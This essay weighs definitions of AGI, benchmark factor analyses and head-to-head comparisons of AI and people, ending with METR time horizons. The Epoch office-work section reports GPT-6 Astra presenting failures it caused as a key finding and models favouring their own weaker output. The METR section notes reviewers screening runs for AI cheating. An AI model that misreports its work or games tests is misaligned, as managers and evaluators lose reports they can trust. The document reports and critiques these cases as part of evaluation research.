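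François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, objected in 2019 to measuring performance at all. He argued that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data, as Krakauer (2026) summarizes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Chollet proposed measuring skill-acquisition efficiency instead, meaning how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience, after allowing for what it knew at the start and how unfamiliar the tasks are. By this measure, if two players reach the same level at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after a million, the first is more intelligent.

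Language models have looked poor by this standard. In an essay that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), Pinker pointed out that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had trained on half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children talk fairly well after three years. Someone who uses Chollet's definition could accept that AI does nearly every existing job better than people and still deny that it is smarter. But the forecast is that machines will *do* the tasks better, which is a claim about skill. Learning efficiency matters to it mainly if the tasks include work that nobody has done before.

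*Levels of AGI*, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, comes closer to the forecast. It rates a system's performance separately from the range of tasks it can do. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" one beats everybody. Only adults with the relevant skill count, so a system that writes English is compared with people fluent in English. A competent AGI has to reach the competent level at *most* cognitive tasks, and it may do far better at some.

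Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, instead adapted their tasks from psychologists' tests of human cognition. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and say they mean "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". The tests cover ten areas, including mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, vision, speed and several kinds of memory. Each area is worth 10% of the score, and a system must score 100% to count as AGI. The tests exclude physical skills and specialised professional knowledge.

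On this test, GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Newer models have since replaced both. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. An AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would get the same 10% for mathematics as GPT-5, because the scale stops at the level of an educated adult. So the definition is harder to meet than the forecast in that it allows no weak areas, but easier in that the AI never has to be better than people.

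The total also depends on how the scores are averaged. *A Definition of AGI* adds the ten scores, so strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) assumes that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, and varies an exponent in the averaging formula to see how much the total changes. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would turn GPT-5's 57% into zero because one of the ten scores is zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades definitions of AGI, praises *A Definition of AGI* for specifying its comparison group precisely, but finds that the definition leaves open whether it is enough for an AI to perform well when prompted.

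High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a stricter standard than being smarter than humans at most tasks. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defined it as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey asked researchers to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". A machine that did 99% of tasks better than human workers would not qualify, nor would one that did every task better but cost more.

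AI Impacts asked other respondents about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two events should come at about the same time, but the combined forecasts put them 69 years apart. People evidently don't work out what a definition implies before they give a date, so a forecaster who answers a formally defined question may be forecasting something vaguer.

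The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, repeatedly asks the same experts and superforecasters about AI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone can score "AGI 2027", gives the panel's definition as AI that surpasses top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The experts were forecasting when most of the panel would agree that this had happened, so a vote decides the outcome. Lee contrasts the panel with the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicted AGI in 2027 without defining it. In the report's defence, Lee concedes that the choice of definition largely decides the answer. This is true, and it is a reason to forecast under several definitions rather than none.

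*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, requires one system to do four things: pass a fairly easy Turing test, score at least 90% on a set of questions about what pronouns refer to, beat 75% of students on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learn to explore all of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play. The system must also be unified enough to do things like explain its answers. A judge can check most of this without having to define intelligence, but four tests cover far less than "most tasks". The conditions can also make the question hard to resolve. For example, the system must have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training, which is hard to establish for a model that learned from much of the internet.

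| Definition | Tasks | Compared with | Needed for success | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Every environment a program can simulate | Nobody | No pass mark | None |
| Chollet | Unfamiliar tasks | Nobody in particular | No pass mark | None |
| *Levels of AGI*, competent | Wide range, non-physical | Median skilled adult | Most tasks | None |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten areas, non-physical | Well-educated adult | Every area | None |
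| HLMI | Everything workers do | Human workers | Every task | Cheaper than people |
| LEAP panel | Non-physical | Top-10% experts | 90% of tasks | Five times the human cost |
| Metaculus, weakly general | Four tests | Varies by test | All four | None |

If the AI from the first example won its 90% of desk tasks against the median professional, it would be a competent AGI. It would not be HLMI, because it loses most physical tasks and a tenth of the desk ones. It would meet the LEAP definition only if it also beat top-10% experts at every desk task it wins, at an acceptable price. Competent AGI is the closest of these definitions to the plain words of the forecast, if "better than the median" replaces "at least as good as". The LEAP definition is much more demanding than a forecast that AI would surpass people at most tasks.

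### Is intelligence one quantity?

Nobody can test an AI on most of the tasks people do, so a judge tests it on some of them and assumes it would do similarly on the others. That is reasonable only if a system that is good at some intellectual tasks tends to be good at the rest. Pinker and Alexander disagree about whether such a general ability exists.

Pinker's 2022 essay defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. Whether a basketball strategy is intelligent depends on whether the team is trying to win or lose, and can also depend on whether the game follows professional or college rules. He concludes that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", and that engineers will build "just better and better gadgets". The best self-driving car might be hopeless at babysitting, and he doesn't see that as a problem.

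Pinker made the same argument in his September 2026 letter. In the passage that Alexander quotes, he objects to treating intelligence as "a quantity of power" that one can extrapolate from animals to dull people, to smart people and then to superintelligence. He describes any intelligent system as "a mechanism which is good at solving some problems but not others", and says it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The philosopher Tim Crane holds a similar view in his interview with Arnold in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (2026).

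Pinker also wrote in 2022 that no logician had ever outlined what general intelligence would consist of, but Legg and Hutter had done so in 2007, starting from almost the same idea as his. They too measure performance separately for every goal and environment, but they then combine the results in a weighted sum. Their definition shows that having many goals and environments doesn't by itself make "general intelligence" meaningless. It doesn't refute Pinker, though, because their weights are hard to defend as the right ones.

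Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that eventually the models will pass people. He says his argument needs nothing more philosophical than that. But he also offers evidence that different abilities tend to correlate. In humans, scores on different mental tests correlate, and psychologists call the common element *g*. Researchers have found something like it in rats, in primates, and across animal species, so chimpanzees really are smarter than mice. Among successive AI models, the ones that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training for those tasks.

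Pinker had already answered the part about humans in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022). He accepts that *g* is real and useful for describing differences between people, but compares it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines often have better sound systems too, but that correlation doesn't explain how engines work. He adds that since the 1970s, programs have been able to recall strings of digits far better than any human. IQ tests include digit recall because people who are good at it tend to be good at other things, but a program can excel at it and be unable to do anything else.

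The digit example is strong evidence against carrying human correlations over to machines, and GPT-5's results on the ten areas are similar evidence from a far more capable system. A person who got full marks in mathematics but couldn't store a single new memory would have a neurological disorder. Alexander's evidence from animals is weaker here than it seems, because those animals all have brains made of neurons and share distant ancestors.

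Alexander's evidence from AI models is more relevant, but Pinker's car comparison can explain some of it. A car from 2020 has better brakes, a better engine and a better radio than one from 1960 because engineers worked on all three. The comparison does not explain Alexander's more important claim, that AI models often improved at things nobody had specifically worked on. If that is right, better general training produced many separate abilities at once, and "gadgets" is a misleading word for them.

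Aaronson tried to avoid the problem of definition by describing an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, only a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within hours. Most people would call that superintelligent, he argued, so the concept makes sense even if nobody can define it. Pinker answered that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein", citing Einstein's belief that only a world government could save humanity, and that experiments would still take just as long. Both replies are fair, but the machine would still beat human physicists at theoretical physics. Aaronson then asked what happens when machines can do everything important much better than people can, whether or not one calls them tools.

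Pinker could be right that intelligence is not one quantity and the forecast could still come true, because separate mechanisms could together beat people at most tasks. But his view casts doubt on whether AI's results on tasks that have been tested carry over to tasks that haven't.

### Do AI test scores share a common factor?

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Statisticians summarise this pattern with a factor, a single number for each person that accounts for as much of the variation in scores as possible. According to Krakauer, the first factor in human tests typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation. Researchers can do the same for AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test.

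AI models' scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated. The research group Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Benchmarks from different categories agreed almost as well (0.68) as those from the same category (0.79). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single number per model comes close to reproducing scores on 39 benchmarks. It also describes a smaller second pattern, called "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models.

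Some of this correlation comes from the passage of time. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so putting old and new models in one table raises the correlations. Alexander's comparison of GPT generations has this problem, which two studies from 2026 tried to avoid.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a public leaderboard from July 2026 and fixed his hypotheses before looking at the data. The main analysis covers 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks (some are the same model at different effort settings). The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks had in common. When Zhu subtracted the part of each score that the model's release date predicted, the share fell to 59.6%. The size of that fall is very uncertain, with a 95% interval running from a 5-point rise to a 33-point drop. The correction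 may also go too far, because greater general ability is part of why newer models are better. The corrected result supports a narrower claim, that among models released at about the same time, those that are good at one thing are mostly good at others.

Krakauer got a similar result from 19 models and five benchmarks, where the first factor's share fell from 90% to 77% after he removed the time trend. But he also found that the factor weakened in newer models, which is the decline his title refers to. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four released after September 2024, when developers began selling models that reason at length before answering. He suggests that AI's underlying abilities are becoming more specialised, but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.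 One factor still dominates Zhu's data, which are newer and far more plentiful, so there isn't much reason yet to believe that the factor has weakened.

Other studies disagree about the number of factors. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes one that found three factors among 29 models (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning) and another in which a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. Zhu cites a third that found eight factors in 44 benchmarks. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement to the choice of models and tests. That is probably most of the explanation, but the statistical rule for when to stop adding factors also matters. Even where one factor fits well, it leaves some correlations between particular tests unexplained. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*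 (2025) found that, after allowing for the general factor, models that did better on a test of common sense tended to do worse on a test of truthfulness.

A common factor is useful for prediction. Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks imitate paid work or multi-step use of software, and he tried to predict each from the other eleven. A plain average of the others accounted for 77% of the differences between models, and three factors accounted for 81%. So someone who knows a model's scores on the other tests can make a good guess at its rank on a test of office work. This supports Alexander on the practical question, at least for tasks that resemble those in benchmarks.

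It is much weaker evidence that a single ability inside the models *causes* the scores. Krakauer lists other possible causes: the models learned from largely the same text, and their developers all work to improve the same well-known benchmarks. The tests may also be too alike. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in ten benchmarks across 156 models, and treated this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing. GPT-5 had no long-term memory storage, but a set of tests that measured nothing like it would not have revealed this.

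A common factor also doesn't show how AI compares with people. Correlations depend on how models rank against one another, not on how good they are, so halving every score in Zhu's table would leave the factor exactly as strong. These tables also include only AI systems, and a scale that orders them sensibly has no natural place for a person who can't do university mathematics but remembers what happened yesterday.

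## Comparing today's AI with people, task by task

The surest way to find out whether AI is better than people at a task is to give it to both and judge their work by the same standard. Relatively few studies do this, because skilled people are expensive to test and companies replace their models every few months. The results also vary widely, and the same model can beat experts on one test and do very badly on another.

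### Mathematics

AI's strongest results are in mathematics. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution in 88 hours. AI's contribution to the idea is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. In October the company posted 722 more manuscripts, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

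The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model made no progress on roughly nine in ten. That result is better than it sounds, because these were presumably open problems, which everyone who tried them had also failed to solve. Comparing the model with people on such a list is unfair to people, since their score is zero by definition.

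First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, has the opposite bias, because it uses problems that people have solved. In early October it gave five AI systems ten problems in fields from geometry to statistics, each with a known solution of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts then met at Carnegie Mellon University to grade the answers without knowing which system had written them. A wrong answer scored worse than no answer.

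GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven of the ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, software that calls Astra many times and checks its work, solved nine for $1,888. Between them, the systems solved all ten. Kimi K3, the only entrant built on a model that anyone can download, made major errors in everything it submitted.

*Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported after the previous round in June that the best model had scored six out of ten and fell short of top mathematicians. A score of nine is still one short by that standard, but the standard is a different specialist for each problem, working without a 24-hour limit. Probably no single mathematician could solve nine problems in such different fields in a day.

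The graders were less impressed by the writing. They judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers got negative average marks for exposition.

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, made a similar complaint in September in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. A more recent proof by OpenAI's AI, about Yang–Mills theory (part of the physics of elementary particles), illustrates their point. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version, but that the company had not yet released the 1,147-page written proof. Other mathematicians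 could therefore learn that the theorem was true before they could read why.

The medallists' objection means that "mathematics" is several tasks, and that AI is much better at some of them, such as solving problems, than at explaining the results to people.

### Designing and choosing research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI with experts at deciding which machine-learning experiments to run and what to conclude from them. It used eight problems, such as choosing the data to train a language model on. The person or model being tested only described experiments. The same separate AI always wrote the code, ran it and reported the results, so programming skill gave little advantage. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of computing on one H100 (an Nvidia AI chip) and 120 hours in total.

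The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and did not let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the human standard.

The main measure is the compute multiplier, the computing time the expert needed to reach a certain score divided by the computing time the model needed to reach it. If the expert used 40 hours to reach their final score and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn averaged the multipliers across problems using a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 and 1 on two problems would average 2.

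Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, meaning it typically needed about 17 hours to get as far as the best expert got in 40. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 was very probably ahead, but with only eight problems it is hard to tell by how much. Fable 5.1, another Claude model, scored 1.7 with an interval that starts at 0.76, so it may not have been ahead. The comparison put the models at some disadvantage, because their scores were averages over six runs, while the human score was the best attempt. A run cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

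The experts were still better than Fable 5.1 at telling a real improvement from luck. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, while the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between repeats and later ignored any gain smaller than that.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI sort 540 of the models' answers by originality, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. The same procedure found none among the human answers either, so it doesn't show whether people are more inventive than the models.

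TasteVal gives contestants a problem, so it doesn't test whether they can choose one worth working on. Anthropic has a separate test of that skill, called TASTE, based on experienced researchers' choices within 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree with those choices 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the model may have done hardly better than guessing. TASTE also measures agreement with experts' opinions, and the experts could be wrong about which proposals would have worked.

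### Forecasting world events

Forecasting is a good task for comparing AI with people because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made, so a model can't have seen them in training. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their past accuracy, with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026. A year earlier they had led by about 20 points.

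Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would produce a gap at least this large more than nine times in ten. The same p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the data would also fit a modest lead for either team and don't prove that the teams are equally good.

The bots came this close only as a team. Ranked individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the top ten bots and trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

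Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, found five bots in the top ten in August, and AFP reported that AI took first and second place when the contest ended. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but wrote a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

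Another comparison offers weaker evidence than its headline suggests. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and used a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer models. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares current AI with people's past performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the objection, but the institute also acknowledges that the extrapolation gets less reliable with time. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus results, because those people and bots forecast in the same season.

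### Office and freelance work

Epoch AI tried to automate its own staff's work, using 11 tasks that included designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task without help (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Epoch then marked the work against a list of what it would expect from an employee.

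In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six recent models met that standard on any task in the November round. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the marks and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that they may not catch their own mistakes.

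Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work, so a mark of 65% doesn't mean that the AI could do two-thirds of an employee's job. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them so little room to write that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, which would have left a manager who believed the report worse off than one who had no report.

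However, the test is biased against AI. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from it because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If Epoch drops each task that AI masters, only tasks that AI can't do will remain. "None of our tasks" therefore doesn't mean that AI can do none of the staff's work, and Epoch now partly automates its charts.

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, with 240 real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Decoder reports that the projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000, or $600 each on average. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's work on the same project, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives rates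 of 15.8% for Fable 5, the highest, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. All three models now have successors.

The professional did better than Fable 5 on about five out of six projects. A typical adult would do far worse than Fable 5, since most people can't use architectural software or make animations. Another freelancer from the same trade would probably fall short of the paid professional on some projects, so we shouldn't expect even competent people to score 100%.

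AI did much better on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, than on the Remote Labor Index. Professionals in each occupation compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. When OpenAI launched GDPval in September 2025, they rated the best model's work at least as good as the expert's in just under half of the comparisons. That same autumn, the best agent scored only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests use professionals' work as the standard, so the difference in scores probably comes mostly from the tasks. Many GDPval tasks end in a document or a spreadsheet, which is much easier for a language model to produce than an animated film.

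### Software

Programmers have used AI to rewrite very large programs quickly. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer, supervising Claude, moved a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days. That is nearly 50,000 lines a day, more than a person could type or think through. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent in about three and a half months, and the engineer who did most of the work thought it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. No team did the same job by hand, so that estimate is the only human comparison.

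Rewriting also suits AI because the old program shows exactly what the new one must do. Deciding what to build is harder to check. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. They studied people who used AI, so their results don't compare AI with people directly. But if writing code were the main constraint on programmers, releases should have risen much more. People still have to decide what users want, review the code and take responsibility for it, and some of the extra code was presumably not worth releasing.

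### Unfamiliar games and physical work

ARC Prize designs its tests so that ordinary people can solve them without training. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore suggests that it can now learn this kind of task about as well as a typical person. But it scored much lower with standard software, which suggests that it depends on help that people don't need.

Commercial games allow a comparison with better players. In the strategy game *Slay the Spire*, a player builds a deck of cards and uses it to survive a long series of fights. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, it won 17% and GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, won 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

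The game is nearly ten years old, so models' training data includes a great deal of writing about it. Epoch therefore also tested the sequel, which came out in 2026. At the sequel's hardest setting, Astra won 35% of runs, against about 95% for top players. Astra scored higher than in the original game only because the sequel's hardest setting is easier, but the result does show that the model wasn't just repeating advice from its training data.

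Epoch AI also tested models on *Earthborne Rangers*, a card game, to see whether they improved as they played. It expects the models do better on a first attempt than many inexperienced people. But newer models scored higher only because they started better, and Epoch found no sign that they had become better at learning during play. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, so this may have changed. If it hasn't, a person who keeps playing should eventually overtake a model that started ahead.

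All these tasks are done on a screen. The best-documented comparison in the physical world is driving. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that its driverless cars had far fewer crashes causing injuries over 56.7 million miles than human drivers in the same cities, though the company has an obvious interest in the result. Driving is also a single skill, and these cars can't do other physical work, such as changing a tyre.

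### Why the results conflict

AI does best on tasks where success is clearly defined, such as writing a valid proof or rewriting a program so that it behaves like the old one. Hong and colleagues saw the same pattern at Epoch, where models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work that needed judgement.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested this. On four of their problems they hid the scoring method and the practice scores, so the models had to judge their own progress. The compute multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never tried the harder version, and they might have done worse on it too. But most real research is more like the harder version, so the figure of 2.3 probably overstates how good Opus 5.5 would be as a working researcher.

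Long tasks are harder partly because errors build up. Suppose a game consists of 50 fights and a player has a 97% chance of surviving each one. The chance of surviving them all is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%. A player with a 99.7% chance per fight would win about 86% of games. A difference of less than three percentage points per fight is enough to produce a gap like the one between Astra and the top players of *Slay the Spire*. An AI can therefore be nearly as good as an expert at every step of a job and still fail the whole job most of the time.

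A task's length doesn't hurt an AI's performance much if the AI can catch its errors along the way. The Navier–Stokes agents worked for 88 hours and Claude's rewrite of Bun took 11 days, and in both cases software could check much of the work as it went. Architects don't have a program that tests whether a client will like a drawing.

The grading method also affects the results. Fable 5.2's result at Epoch is 82% if one counts marks and zero if one counts tasks that met the standard. The Remote Labor Index counts only whole projects, so an AI that did most of a project well would get no credit for it. Experts also notice things that automatic checks miss. For example, a proof checker would have accepted Astra's correct solutions in First Proof regardless of their citations.

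Models may also have seen a test's questions or answers in training, which makes them look better than they are. TasteVal keeps its problems secret to prevent this, and *Slay the Spire 2* and the forecasting contests mostly avoid it because they are new. Memorization may partly explain the large gap between results on older public benchmarks and results on unfamiliar work, but it can't explain the strong results in forecasting or on TasteVal.

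The choice of tasks can also make AI look worse than it is. Test designers want hard tasks because easy ones don't separate the best models from one another. According to Epoch AI, the tasks in APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work by bankers, consultants and lawyers, were made harder using language models, and it is unclear how closely they still resemble ordinary work. An ordinary working day is full of easy tasks, which matter a great deal to a forecast about *most* tasks. A model that fails every task in a hard test may still be better than people at much of the rest of the job. These tests also all leave out plenty of other intellectual work, such as teaching a class or settling a quarrel between colleagues.

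The table compares the best AI result in each family with people. "Inferred" marks a judgement that seems safe from the results, although nobody ran that exact comparison. "Not measured" means that none of the studies above made the comparison.

| Task family | Typical people | Professionals | Best humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving mathematical problems | Ahead (inferred) | Ahead (inferred) | Ahead on some problems, behind on others |
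| Explaining mathematics and citing earlier work | Not measured | Behind | Behind (inferred) |
| Designing machine-learning experiments | Ahead (inferred) | Ahead | Not measured |
| Judging which research is worth doing | Not measured | Behind | Not measured |
| Forecasting world events | Ahead | Level | Level |
| Epoch's office tasks | Not measured | Behind | Behind (inferred) |
| Freelance projects | Ahead (inferred) | Behind on about five in six | Behind (inferred) |
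| Rewriting existing software | Ahead (inferred) | Ahead on speed (inferred) | Not measured |
| Deciding what software to build | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Learning unfamiliar games | About level (inferred) | Not measured | Behind |
| Driving | Ahead on safety | Not measured | Not measured |
| Other physical work | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

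## Measuring how fast AI is improving

The simplest way to measure progress is to give each new model the same test as the last one. FrontierMath is a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In late 2024 the best score was 2%. By the end of 2025 it was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark. Todd puts it at 94% by September 2026. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest group of problems.

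### Why a rise from 2% to 4% is a big step

Percentage scores distort the pace of improvement. If a model improves steadily, its score hardly moves at first because nearly all the problems are too hard for it. The score then rises quickly as the model becomes able to solve the many problems of medium difficulty, and hardly moves again once only the hardest few are left.

Statisticians often correct for this by using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A score of 2% means odds of 1 to 49, and 4% means 1 to 24, so going from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by 2.04. Going from 10% to 20% takes the odds from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4, which multiplies them by 2.25. The two steps are therefore nearly equal, while a rise from 10% to 12%, which also adds two points, multiplies the odds by only 1.23. Taking the logarithm turns these multiplications into distances that one can add up:

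log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the score as a fraction. The three steps come to 0.71, 0.81 and 0.20. Todd says that overlooking this was one reason his own early forecasts were too slow.

Scores on a single benchmark rise too unevenly to show whether progress is accelerating. On this scale, FrontierMath scores rose by 3.5 between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and by another 3.1 in the first nine months or so of 2026. Those figures suggest fairly steady progress with a modest speed-up, but the result depends on the starting date. Epoch AI also lists a score of 24% for OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, and the jump from 2% to 24% makes up nearly four-fifths of the first rise. Measured from just after o3, progress was slow in 2025 and very fast in 2026. FrontierMath is also now close to saturation, the point at which scores are so near the maximum that they no longer show progress.

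### Combining many benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* deals with saturation by putting many benchmarks on one scale. A statistical model uses all the scores at once to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI is. The index can then compare an old model that was tested only on an easy benchmark with a new one that was tested only on a hard benchmark, if a middling model was tested on both.

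Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answers without reasoning at length first, scored 130 on Epoch AI's index in June 2024. By February 2025, the best model of that kind had reached 135.8. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, as Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Scores therefore rose by about 0.8 points a month in the first period and 1.6 in the second. The comparison is rough because part of the second rise came from the switch to models that do reason at length.

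Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested whether a single straight line from 2023 onward fitted four measures of AI progress, and found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of them. The best fit was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and was about two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine an exact rate.

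The index also hides differences between subjects. Astra scored 170 on Epoch's mathematics version but 164 on the software version, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. A score of 166 doesn't show whether a model could do a week of a person's work.

### Time horizons

METR instead measures progress in human working time, and its paper *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish a set of tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks, METR defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts.

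METR then gives the same tasks to an AI, usually six times each, along with software that lets it use tools. Reviewers look for runs in which the AI cheated. Next, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the AI has an even chance of success. The number b sets how quickly the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, doubling the length halves the odds of success. An AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would succeed on 67% of 20-hour tasks and 80% of 10-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be 10 hours. With a smaller b, the two horizons would be further apart. METR repeats the process for successive models and plots their horizons against their release dates.

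The name is a little misleading. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people, and AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster. An AI with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

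*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. It estimated o3's 50% horizon at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 the 50% horizon had reached about a working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and was doubling every 3.6 months. The 80% horizon is much shorter. Todd says it reached three hours in April 2026.

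These figures roughly agree. An increase from 110 minutes in April 2025 to 40 hours in September 2026 is about four and a half doublings in 17 months, or one every 3.8 months. Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, the doubling time is 3.1 months. METR changed its tasks during this period, so neither doubling time is exact.

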